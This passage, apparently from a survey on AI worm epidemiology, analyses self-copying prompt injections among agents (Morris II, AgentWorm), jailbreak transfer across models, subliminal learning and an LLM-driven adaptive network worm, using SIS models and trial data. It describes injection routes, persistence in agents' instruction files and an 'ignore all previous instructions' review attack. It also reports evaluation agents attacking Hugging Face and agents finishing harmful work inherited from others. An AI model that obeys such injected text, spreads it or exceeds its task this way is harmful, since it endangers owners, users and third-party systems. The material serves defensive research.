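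In a simulation with two sites of equal size, average activity and R0, the best allocation gave more licences to the site whose hosts were more alike. This follows from the formula for unequal contacts. Suppose R0 is 3 at both sites, with identical hosts at one and a CV of 1 at the other. The first licence prevents one infection before R reaches 1 at the uniform site, but only about 0.54 at the varied site, because the worm removes the heavy spreaders there by infecting them. In the simulations, the best allocation also minimised total infections, and poor allocations performed worse by up to tens of percentage points.

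The result applies to limiting an outbreak. To prevent one at a site, the share of hosts that need randomly placed licences is still 1 − 1/R0, however much the hosts vary. Tavori and Levy assumed that antivirus protection is complete, that cleaned hosts cannot catch the worm again and that sites do not infect each other. If a worm can move between sites, it might return to the varied site, which has few licences, and the operator would need a matrix that includes infections between sites. Tavori and Levy left weakly connected sites to later work. Their tests used artificial gamma and power-law distributions, so they don't show how much real sites differ or whether an operator could measure the differences well enough to use the algorithm.

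## 2024 to 2026: prompts that copy themselves between AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as a mailbox, a file system or a command line. The model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text, so it may follow an instruction in an email as if its owner had given it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injection as a form of social engineering, in which a third party misleads the model by adding malicious instructions to the conversation.

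Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe how such an instruction can become a worm among agents that keep files between sessions. An agent saves outside text to a file, later reads the file back into its context, and acts on it, for example by messaging other agents. None of this requires a conventional software flaw, and the agent may have permission for every step. Zha and Wang conclude that reading can be more dangerous than writing, because what an agent reads can change its decisions.

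A language model can respond differently to the same text, so an agent may adopt the text on one occasion and ignore it on another. Its resistance is therefore at least partly leaky.

### Email assistants and a million simulated agents

Morris II, a worm that researchers built in 2024, spread between email assistants that search a store of old messages and add the relevant ones to the model's prompt. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) showed that a self-copying prompt could make an assistant reveal confidential data and contaminate the message stores of other assistants. An assistant can pass on the prompt only while its searches find the contaminated message, and *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that the infection ends when they stop finding it.

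*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other early demonstrations. Prompt Infection used text that copies itself between communicating agents. Agent Smith used an image that makes a model ignore its safety training. In simulations of up to a million agents, all running the same model, the image started in one agent's memory and spread through the population as the agents interacted in pairs.

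The SIS model describes this kind of spread. Suppose agents pair up at random in each round, and only one agent in each pair can pass the image to the other. Write i for the share of agents carrying the image, b for the chance that a carrier in the passing role infects its partner, and γ for the chance per round that a carrier loses the image:

di/dt = b × i × (1 − i) / 2 − γ × i

A carrier is in the passing role only half the time, so R is b / (2γ). The image dies out if b is at most 2γ. Otherwise, the share of agents carrying it settles at 1 − 2γ/b. With b = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, R is 4 and three quarters of the agents end up carrying the image. Population size doesn't affect the threshold, and in this example a population a thousand times larger takes only about 23 more rounds to reach the same share.

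If the image worked on only a share v of the agents, v × b would have to exceed 2γ for it to spread. A population that runs a single model is a monoculture, with v equal to 1, so it can't show whether diversity would have stopped the image.

### AgentWorm's 2,250 trials

OpenClaw is an open-source framework for agents that people run on their own machines, and more than 40,000 copies were active in April 2026. An OpenClaw agent starts each session by loading its standing instructions from text files, which it can also edit. Zhang and colleagues built a worm that gets itself written into these files and tested it on unmodified OpenClaw agents in an isolated network.

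The worm could arrive through a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace or a direct message, and it carried one of three harmful tasks. The researchers ran each of the nine combinations of route and task 50 times on each of five models. In each trial, an infected agent could make up to three attempts on its target, each of up to eight conversation turns. A trial counted as a success only if the worm changed the target's instructions, carried out its task after a restart and then appeared in the target's messages to others.

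| Model | Web page | Add-on | Direct message | All trials | All trials, first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 22% |
| Average | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% | 46% |

The worm succeeded three times as often on Minimax-M2.5 as on Kimi-K2.5 when it spread by direct message. When it spread through add-ons, it succeeded in about nine out of ten trials on every model except Kimi-K2.5. A mixture of these models would slow a worm that spreads by direct message much more than one that spreads through add-ons.

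In Zhang and colleagues' data, success depended on the harmful task as well as the route, although they conclude that it depends entirely on the route. Average success was 69%, 62% and 57% for the three tasks, a difference too large to be chance with 750 trials each. On GLM-5, direct messages succeeded in 62% of trials with one task and 16% with another.

Repeated attempts raised the worm's success rate on every model, which would not happen if resistance were all-or-nothing. The rate rose less than it would have if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. Three such attempts would have raised it from 22% to 53% on Kimi-K2.5 and from 48% to 86% on GLM-5, but the measured rates were 40% and 56%. Resistance therefore seems to lie between these two extremes, though part of the shortfall has other causes. The rates are averages over easy and hard combinations, and retrying adds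 little to the easy ones. The worm also stopped retrying once it had changed the target's instructions, even if a later step failed.

An agent can spread the worm without doing its other harm. Kimi-K2.5 often refused to run the worm's commands after a restart and carried out the task in only 48% of trials, but it passed the worm on in 55%. Only passing it on matters for R, so the success rates in the table somewhat understate how easily the worm spreads. Agents also did not recover by themselves. In all 90 further trials, the worm was still in the agent's instructions after five restarts.

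The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection, 30 for each route, for up to five hops. The average chain was 4.8 hops long for add-ons, 4.1 for web pages and 3.0 for direct messages. With add-ons and web pages, every victim gets the text from the same fixed source. With direct messages, each agent rewrites the text before sending it on, and the wording becomes vaguer and less commanding. The success rate per hop for direct messages was 74%, compared with 96% in the main trials on Minimax-M2.5, the default model. If the 74% is the number of successful hops divided by the number attempted, hardly any of the direct-message chains completed all five hops, while about 24 of the 30 add-on chains did. Predictions based on single-hop success rates can therefore overestimate how far a worm will spread when agents rewrite its text at each hop.

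### The projection to 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues used an SIS model to project their results onto 40,000 agents. In each cycle, an infected agent contacts k others and succeeds with probability a, and owners clean a fraction γ of the infected agents. While infection is rare, the number infected is multiplied in each cycle by

(1 + k × a) × (1 − γ)

and the share infected eventually settles at

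i = 1 − ln(1/(1 − γ)) / ln(1 + k × a)

With five contacts a cycle and 5% of infections cleaned, this gives an infected share of 97% for a population running Minimax-M2.5 and 95% for one running Kimi-K2.5. If owners clean half the infected agents every cycle, the shares are still 58% and 37%.

The paper uses R0 for k × a, which is 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. These figures are new infections per cycle, whereas R0 normally means new infections over the whole course of an infection. The paper calculates that the ratio that determines the SIS threshold is between 21 and 32 when owners clean 5% of infected agents each cycle.

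The paper gives two times for Minimax-M2.5 to approach its final level of infection, about five cycles and seven to eight cycles. Only the second fits the formula, which gives fewer than 3,000 infected agents out of 40,000 after five cycles, starting from one. The paper doesn't state how long a cycle is, so the projection doesn't show whether owners would have hours or months to respond.

The worm dies out in only one of the published cases, where each infected agent has one contact per cycle, the success rate is the average 63%, and half of all infections are cleaned each cycle. The number infected is then multiplied by 1.63 × 0.5 ≈ 0.8 each cycle. But this assumes that owners can clean an agent in the same cycle it catches the worm. If they can clean it only from the next cycle on, the multiplier is 1 + 0.63 − 0.5 = 1.13 and the worm spreads.

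The projection also assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts. Zhang and colleagues call five contacts conservative, but they didn't measure how many agents a typical OpenClaw agent talks to. Agents in a group chat may keep meeting the same few others, which slows a worm, while an agent in many groups acts as a hub and can speed it up.

The calculation also assumes that resistance is fully leaky, meaning that an agent that resists the worm at one contact may be infected at the next. If the worm instead always worked on 40% of the agents running Kimi-K2.5 and never on the others, early growth would be the same, but the infection would settle at about 38% of all agents instead of 95%.

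Every curve also uses the same success rate for all 40,000 agents. Five curves each represent a population running one model, and a sixth applies the average rate of 63% to every agent. None represents a population in which some agents run Kimi-K2.5 and others Minimax-M2.5, so the projection does not show the effect of mixing models.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that spread would be slower in practice than in their tests, because real channels carry many other messages, people may notice a suspicious request, and some owners change the default settings.

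### Defences tested on several models

The same researchers tested defences on four of the models, leaving out Nemotron-3-Super. Some of these defences were warnings added to the agent's instructions, taken from advice that OpenClaw users share. General advice to be careful lowered the worm's average success rate from 65% to 55%. Telling agents to treat outside content as data and not as instructions gave 53%, close enough to 55% that the difference could be chance. Explicitly banning agents from changing their own instructions at an outsider's request lowered the rate to 37%. At that rate, an infected agent that contacts five others per cycle would still infect almost two of them. When the warnings failed, the agent had usually read both the warning and the worm in the same file and followed the worm, whose instructions were more specific.

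OpenClaw can also restrict which commands an agent may run. This blocked all the harmful tasks, so the attack's overall success rate fell to zero, but the worm still reached the instructions in 75% of trials and spread onward in 70%. An owner who checked only for damage would miss the infection.

Running the agent's tools in a sandbox, a container whose contents disappear when the session ends, stopped AgentWorm completely on all four models. The worm has to survive a restart, and its changes to the agent's instructions disappeared with the container. This resistance is all-or-nothing and doesn't depend on which model the agent runs. The sandbox would not stop a worm that copied itself to other agents within a single session, or one that escaped the container through a flaw.

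Few owners seem to use the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and none enabled the sandbox. Owners who publish their settings may be unusual, but there is no obvious reason they would be less careful than other owners.

Defences can also make agents less useful. Wu and colleagues cite a study of malicious instructions that spread over several hops, in which measures that reduced the spread could also make the agents cooperate less well.

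### From one framework to another

Agents can differ in their framework as well as their model. Zhang and colleagues tested their worm on OpenClaw and on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, using Minimax-M2.5 for both. Hermes scans add-ons before installing them, and it blocked the worm's original add-ons every time. After the researchers adapted the worm, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for add-ons on OpenClaw. They take this as evidence that the weakness lies in a design that many frameworks share. That interpretation is reasonable, but the unmodified worm failed on Hermes, so the two frameworks were different software variants for this attack even though they ran the same model.

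Zha and Wang reported in May 2026 that a worm had crossed between frameworks without such adaptation. They wrote a program that searches a framework's source code for places where stored text can reach the model, and it found 31 in the three open-source frameworks they studied. In 26 of these, the text enters the user prompt, which models treat as a current request. In the other five, it enters the system prompt, which holds background instructions. In their tests, the worm made three hops across different frameworks with no human action after the first message.

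Their results are hard to use in an epidemic model. They describe compliance as "High" for text in the user prompt and "Lower" for text in the system prompt, but withhold both rates until a later version. They also withhold the names and versions of the frameworks while the developers work on fixes. Their tests show that using several frameworks doesn't guarantee protection, but without the rates nobody can calculate R or say how much protection using several frameworks gives.

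Zha and Wang also propose a defence, RTW-A, which tracks text that outsiders have influenced. It prevents the agent from saving such text and later reading it back into its context, and limits risky actions after the agent has had to read something from outside. They prove that these measures stop an attacker's text from completing the cycle of writing, reading and acting. The proof covers worms that persist through files, whichever model the agents run.

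### Live products and OpenAI's simulations

TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that the security company Radware found a prompt injection flaw in the feature that connects ChatGPT to email and other services. Radware identified four uses for the flaw, including spreading the malicious prompt further through the victim's inbox. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025. Radware's work was a demonstration, and the report describes no outbreak.

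On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found self-replicating prompt injections in simulations. OpenAI describes GPT-Red as an automated attacker that sends a prompt, observes how a GPT model responds and tries again. It found the first case on 27 June, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). In the examples, research models based on GPT-5.4-mini copied an injection into emails and files, and GPT-5.5 copied one into Slack messages.

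Each example shows one agent copying the injection, not a chain of agents infecting one another. A worm must copy itself, but R also depends on how often the next agent reads the copy and follows its instructions.

CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it had seen no sign of these injections in real incidents or anywhere else outside its training environments. This is useful evidence of what OpenAI has observed, but the company may not see attacks on agents that other people operate.

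OpenAI has made self-replication one of the goals GPT-Red pursues when it attacks models in training, and expects future models to better resist self-replicating injections. Retraining simultaneously protects every agent that moves to the new model, an advantage of a monoculture. But if an injection still works on that model, all those agents remain exposed to it.

### Susceptibility without an outbreak

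The closest thing to an epidemic among agents came in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No self-copying prompt is known to have been involved. Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent cite an investigation which found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. It isn't known how the agents found the board. One agent's plan may have spread to the others, or they may have arrived at the same idea independently.

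Wu and colleagues proposed that such failures develop like an epidemic. One agent departs from its task by accident, others adopt its plan and pass it on, and the failure grows if the plan spreads faster than agents recover or people stop them. They tested two of the necessary conditions separately.

The first question was whether agents on separate tasks can communicate. In one widely used test setup, agents ran in separate containers on the same default network, and the researchers could pass data from one container to the other using only the agents' ordinary tools. A contact network can thus exist where nobody meant to create one. A different setup blocked the transfer by giving each task its own network.

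The second was whether an agent continues harmful work that another has begun. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios and ran each under three conditions: the agent received a legitimate task, a direct request to do something harmful, or an instruction to continue from the record of an agent about to take the harmful step.

| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Unfinished harmful work |
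|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (modified) | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The percentages show how often the agent carried out the harmful action. The highest rates come from a model with weakened refusals, which had also written the harmful records, so 40% to 85% is a better range for ordinary models. The researchers ran each scenario only once per condition. A true rate of up to about 14% could still produce no harm in 20 runs, so the first column doesn't show that agents rarely start such behaviour by themselves.

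The last two columns show that in nine scenarios, Deepseek-v4-flash did harm when it inherited unfinished work but not when it received the direct request. No scenario showed the reverse. A model's refusal of harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to whether it will join in when another agent has already started.

Wu and colleagues gave each agent a prepared record as if it were the agent's own earlier work. They didn't test whether the agent would pass the plan on, so none of this was an outbreak. In their model, R0 for identical agents is d × q, where d is the number of handoffs an affected agent makes before it recovers or someone stops it, and q is the chance that the recipient adopts the plan. If every agent that did harm also passed the plan on, an epidemic would need more than 2.5 handoffs per agent to sustain itself at a q of 40%, and about 1.2 at a q of 85%. They didn't measure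 d, and they caution against estimating R0 from their results.

For a population with several models, they use a next-generation matrix in which each model is a group. Each entry needs its own value of q, because agents running one model may be more susceptible to text from some models than from others. Their experiment used records from a single model, so it gives at most a rough estimate of q for one column. To estimate the rest, researchers would have to test how well harmful text from each model works on every other model.

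## 2025 and 2026: measuring how far one attack works across AI models

With ordinary software, the vulnerable share v is the share of hosts that run the variant under attack. An injection written for one AI model may also work on others, and on each of them it may work only some of the time. Let w_j be the share of hosts running model j and a_j the chance that a given attack succeeds on it. Then

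v = Σ w_j × a_j

AgentWorm, for example, succeeded in 40% to 84% of trials depending on the model, and v would be 63% in a population split equally among the five models tested. R is still v × R0 if agents contact one another at random, all infected agents are equally active and the worm's text doesn't change as it spreads. Under these conditions, an infected agent's model doesn't affect whether the next agent catches the worm, so the average v can replace the next-generation matrix.

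To estimate the a_j, researchers measure transfer rates. A transfer rate is the fraction of attacks successful on one model (the source) that also succeed, unchanged, on another (the target). Suppose ten models are equally common and an attack always works on its source. Then v is 10% if the attack never transfers, but averages 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% if the transfer rate to each of the other nine is 50%. Most of that 55% comes from models the attacker never tested.

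### From nonsense strings to plain language

The best-known early work on transfer is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2023). Its method adds a string of text to a forbidden request, then repeatedly changes parts of the string to make the model more likely to begin its answer with an agreement such as "Sure". The final string usually looks like nonsense. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) notes that strings optimised on open models, whose internals anyone can inspect, also worked on commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

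Strings of this kind transfer much less well to later commercial models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapted the method to agents that handle email, payments, travel bookings and workplace chat. The researchers optimised injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and reused them unchanged on seven other models. They tested 20 combinations of tasks in which the injections had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B. The success rate was 48% to 61% on Qwen3-4B, 22% to 36% on larger Qwen models, at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Model families behave much like software variants against these attacks, since injections optimised on a Qwen model rarely worked outside the Qwen family.

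Hofer and colleagues conclude more generally that attacks optimised on small open models don't transfer to frontier models, but they tested transfer only for the optimised strings. They also had a language model write injections in ordinary English, which worked nearly twice as often as the optimised strings on Qwen3-4B. Readable attacks can transfer from an open model to stronger ones. In *ContextualJailbreak* by Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), 40 attacks found on the open model gpt-oss-120B worked 70% of the time on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7.

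### The Arena's transfer matrix

A large set of attacks written by people comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). In the competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of this. Of the attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

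The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, on all 13 models and two others. The table shows part of the resulting matrix.

| Attacks that had broken | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more (repeat) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | 12–69% |
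| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 109–182 each | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks that broke the most resistant model usually worked on the others too, while attacks that broke Qwen3 VL worked mainly on other vulnerable models. Because v is a weighted average of success rates, the average attack in the first row has a v of at least 44% in any mixture of these models.

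Despite this high transfer rate, very few attempts succeeded. Participants needed about 200 attempts for each success on Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those figures measure how hard it is to find a working attack, which a worm's author has to do only once, before releasing the worm. The worm then copies the text that worked, so its spread depends on how often that text works on the next agent. Successes on each model also rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

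Few attacks written for other models worked on Opus 4.5. It failed on 2.5% of the 2,679 attacks, or about 67, but at least 22 of these were repeats of attacks that had already broken it. That leaves at most about 45 successes among the 2,635 attacks that came from other models, or 1.7%.

### TRAP and the nested pattern

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar asymmetry in a more controlled test. The researchers combined 18 ordinary tasks on copies of six popular websites with 35 injection templates, and ran all 630 combinations on six models. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link, which happened in 13% of runs with GPT-5 and 43% with DeepSeek-R1. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 transferred to the other five models at an average rate of 82.5%, compared with 39.1% for attacks that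 worked on DeepSeek-R1.

Korgul and colleagues conclude that the attacks that break the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that break weaker ones. The asymmetry in transfer rates doesn't establish this by itself. Every attack ran on every model, so two models share the same number of successful attacks whichever is the source, and the rates differ only because the models' totals differ. GPT-5 fell to 80 attacks and DeepSeek-R1 to 273, and 71 attacks succeeded against both. Those 71 are 89% of GPT-5's total but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. Even if all 80 had worked on both models, the second figure would have been only 29%.

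A better test compares the measured rates with two extremes. In one, an attack's success on one model is unrelated to its success on another. In the other, the models are perfectly nested, so every attack that works on a model also works on all models with more successful attacks. The table gives average transfer rates to the other five models, calculated from the TRAP data.

| Source model | Successes out of 630 | If unrelated | Measured | If perfectly nested |
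|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 28% | 83% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 27% | 70% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 26% | 69% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 25% | 55% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 24% | 51% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 21% | 39% | 49% |

In every row, the measured rate is closer to the nested extreme, so the models fail on many of the same attacks. However, much of the difference between 82.5% and 39.1% comes from how many attacks worked on each source.

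A low attack success rate also does not always mean that a model is good at resisting attacks. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22% of the tasks when nobody was attacking it, so some attacks may have failed because it could not use the websites well enough for them to work.

### What nesting does to a mixed population

Suppose models can be strictly ranked by strength, so that any attack that works on one also works on every weaker one. The vulnerable share v is then the share of hosts running the strongest model an attack can break or any weaker model. Splitting the hosts that run weaker models among more brands doesn't change v. An attack that always works on the strongest model has a v of 100%, however many models there are.

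An average transfer rate hides this. Under strict nesting, every attack that works on a stronger model also works on the weaker ones, but the transfer rate in the other direction can be close to zero if far more attacks work on the weaker models. The average over all pairs is then about 50%. In the example with ten equally common models, a defender using that average would expect a v of 55%, but an attack that breaks the strongest model has a v of 100%. If each attack instead had an independent 50% chance of working on each of the other nine models, only one in 512 attacks would work on all of them.

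Strict nesting also removes the usual reason to diversify. With ordinary software, moving hosts to a second product always lowers v for attacks on the first. Under strict nesting, moving hosts from the strongest model to any other never lowers v, and it raises v for every attack that only the strongest model resists. A population that runs only the strongest model would therefore be at least as well protected as any mixture.

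Real models are only partly nested. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in 100 conference papers and asked AI models to score the papers from 1 to 10. One hidden text, which recommended acceptance, raised the average score given by GPT-5 by 0.82 and that given by Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 0.04. A second text, which also told the model to ignore all previous instructions and write a positive review, raised Gemini's average by 1.91 and GPT-5's by only 0.20. These are score changes, not success rates, but they show that neither model is more resistant to every text. Using a mix of the two models would limit the effect of either text, unless an attacker used both texts.

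The Arena's ranking changes in a similar way. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro during the competition, but when the organisers reran the selected attacks, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL, the most vulnerable model, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL and on none of the commercial models.

### How reliable the transfer rates are

The 44–81% range comes from only 44 attacks. A measured transfer rate of 44% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 58%. In the two main rounds of the competition, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. These may have been easy scenarios in which almost any attack would have worked on the other models. The matrix combines all scenarios, so it doesn't distinguish strong attacks from easy scenarios.

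TRAP shows how much the setting can matter, since 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures involved a button and three a link. If half of the 630 combinations used buttons, this imbalance alone would raise the expected GPT-5-to-DeepSeek-R1 transfer rate from 43% to about 59%. The measured rate was 89%, so buttons explain part of the overlap but not most of it. Whether the setting or the text causes the overlap may not matter much to a defender, since a worm's author can choose both.

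Participants in the Arena also reused attacks. They could see what worked on one model and adapt it to another, which Dziemian and colleagues warn may inflate the transfer rates. An attack recorded as having broken Opus 4.5 may have begun as one that worked on weaker models, so its success on those models would be unsurprising. The organisers also found 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant, all telling the agent that it was inside a simulation with special controls. Together these worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They are strong evidence that one template can work widely, but they shouldn't count as 63 independent tests.

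The organisers ran each selected attack only once per model, and many failed even on the model they had originally broken, so some of the original successes were lucky. A worm's author could test candidates repeatedly and keep the most reliable. In this respect, the matrix may understate the transfer rate of a carefully chosen attack.

The test conditions mostly favoured the attackers. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers asked companies to switch off the filters that normally screen a model's input and output. Most models also ran without the step-by-step reasoning that many products use. Turning reasoning on for Kimi K2 lowered the success rate of the selected attacks from 35% to 30%.

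Above all, none of these attacks had to spread. An attack succeeded if the agent took one harmful action in the Arena or clicked once in TRAP. A self-copying prompt must also reach another agent in working form, so its v could be much lower than these transfer rates.

The selected attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time but on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, only 16% of the time. If every host moved from the old model to the new one, v for the average attack in this set would fall by almost two thirds without any increase in diversity. However, nobody had written attacks for Gemini 3 Pro during the competition, so the 16% rate is weak evidence of how well it would withstand new ones. Transfer rates also apply only to attacks reused word for word. Yet *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that a trained attacker model can write successful injections for models it did not train on.

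### Why text transfers

Gupta and colleagues explain transfer by distinguishing two kinds of attack. A data-space attack changes a model's input, such as the text, while a representation-space attack directly changes the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers into which it converts that input.

Their mathematical example has two models that give the same output for every input. The first turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and outputs w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. The second applies an invertible transformation Q to these internal numbers and adjusts its weights to compensate. Any change to x therefore has the same effect on both outputs, so a data-space attack transfers perfectly. Adding an amount δ to the internal numbers changes the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which are equal only if the two representations are aligned.

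If Q is a random rotation, the effect on the second model is equally likely to have the same sign as the effect on the first or the opposite sign. It is typically 1/√H as large, or about 1.6% for H = 4,096 internal numbers.

Real models don't compute identical functions, so the proof shows why text can transfer but not how often it will. Models trained on similar data for similar purposes tend to respond to text in similar ways. For example, they all learn to follow written instructions, and a well-written injection looks like an instruction. Nonsense strings seldom transfer between model families, presumably because they exploit quirks of one model.

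Gupta and colleagues optimised sequences of 80 internal vectors to make one language model give harmful answers. These sequences had almost no effect on other models with internal vectors of the same length. They also optimised text strings on pairs of models that accept both text and images, then tried the strings on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher on models built on the same language model.

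Images are an exception. In these models, a separate component converts an image into internal numbers, so an image attack acts much like a representation-space attack. Two earlier studies had failed to transfer image attacks between such models, and Gupta and colleagues succeeded only when the models' representations were closely aligned. A mixture of models might therefore have stopped the Agent Smith image, which spread among copies of one model, even if it would not stop a text worm.

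Text attacks also transfer better between models with similar internals. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), Angell, Brinkmann and He tested 10,329 attack prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured similarity by checking whether two models placed the same harmless prompts close together in their internal representations. For the most similar pairs, an attack's strength on one model always predicted well whether it worked on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many weaknesses, so different internals don't guarantee protection.

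The researchers then trained some models to imitate the harmless answers of a model from another family. This made each imitator more similar to the original, and attacks on the imitator worked better on the original. The experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation that similarity helps attacks transfer, because the researchers changed similarity deliberately. It also suggests that if developers train their models on one another's output, a population of models may be less diverse than its brand names imply.

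### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a way for models to influence one another that depends much more on the base model, the model that developers train further to make a finished version. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) summarises the method. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a favourite animal, writes text unrelated to the trait, often just number sequences. A "student" model trained on this text then becomes more likely to show the trait. Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required teacher and student to share a base model.

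Training on a teacher model's output can affect a student much more when the two share a base model. In an experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model prompted to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A student with the same base, trained on those sequences, named the cat as its favourite in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised a same-base student's accuracy at counting letters from about 27% to 44%. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, almost the same as the 9.3% scored by a comparison model whose teacher lacked the skill.

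*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation similar to the one for representation-space attacks. It proposes that the trait corresponds to a direction in the teacher's internal numbers, which the student picks up from slight patterns in the text. Directions from each of two versions of the same OLMo model partly worked in the other, but directions did not work across model families.

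Transfer can also occur between models that do not share a base. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found it between models that differed in their starting weights, training text, size or architecture. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which hidden influence passed between model families when the teacher model wrote natural language instead of numbers.

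Subliminal learning can't spread through messages between agents as a prompt worm can, because the student model has to be trained on the teacher's output. It could spread between generations of models if developers use one model's text to train the next. For traits carried by number sequences, a mixture of base models would then provide much of the protection that a mixture of software products provides against a worm with one exploit. Products built on the same base model would count as a single variant, even if they had different names.

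## 2026: attackers that fit the attack to each host

The vulnerable share v is defined for a fixed attack. Even a worm with several exploits or a hit list uses only attacks that its author chose before releasing it.

If the worm makes a new attack for each host, v becomes the share of hosts with any weakness it can find. That share rises as the worm searches longer, but it may not depend on the number of products. Suppose 30% of the installations of every product have a weakness the worm can find. With ten equally common products that share no flaws, a fixed attack works on at most 3% of all hosts, while a worm that tailors its attacks has a v of 30%. Increasing the number of products to a hundred lowers the fixed attack's maximum to 0.3% but leaves the tailored worm's v at 30%.

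### A worm on 33 different machines

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues in a Toronto-led group reported experiments with a worm that fits its attack to each host, using an openly available language model. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 Linux, Windows and smart-device hosts. They had planted at least one weakness on every host, either a published software flaw or a mistake such as a default password. On average, the worm gained administrator rights on 23.1 hosts and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network.

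In the run the paper maps in detail, the worm infected 27 hosts through 27 different weaknesses. A worm carrying only one of those attacks would probably have reached at most a few machines. Three hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended, and the worm gained full control of them in 41 of 67 attempts.

These results show that a mixture of operating systems and flaws doesn't by itself stop a worm that can adapt. They can't show what v would be in a real organisation, because the researchers gave every host a weakness, which set v to 100%.

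Variety still made some difference. The worm succeeded in 72% and 63% of attempts in two categories of attack typical of Linux machines, but in 34% to 49% of attempts in the other three, one of which was specific to Windows. Guan and colleagues attribute these differences partly to what the model had learned in training, so better models may reduce them.

By the paper's own counts, the worm broke in on 346 of 954 attempts, or 36%. The paper also gives an overall success rate of 44%, but that covers only the 785 attempts that had already identified the right weakness. In 306 of the 954 attempts, or 32%, the worm ended up with a new working copy. Resistance was leaky, since a host that withstood one copy could fall to the next.

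### Trained attackers for prompts

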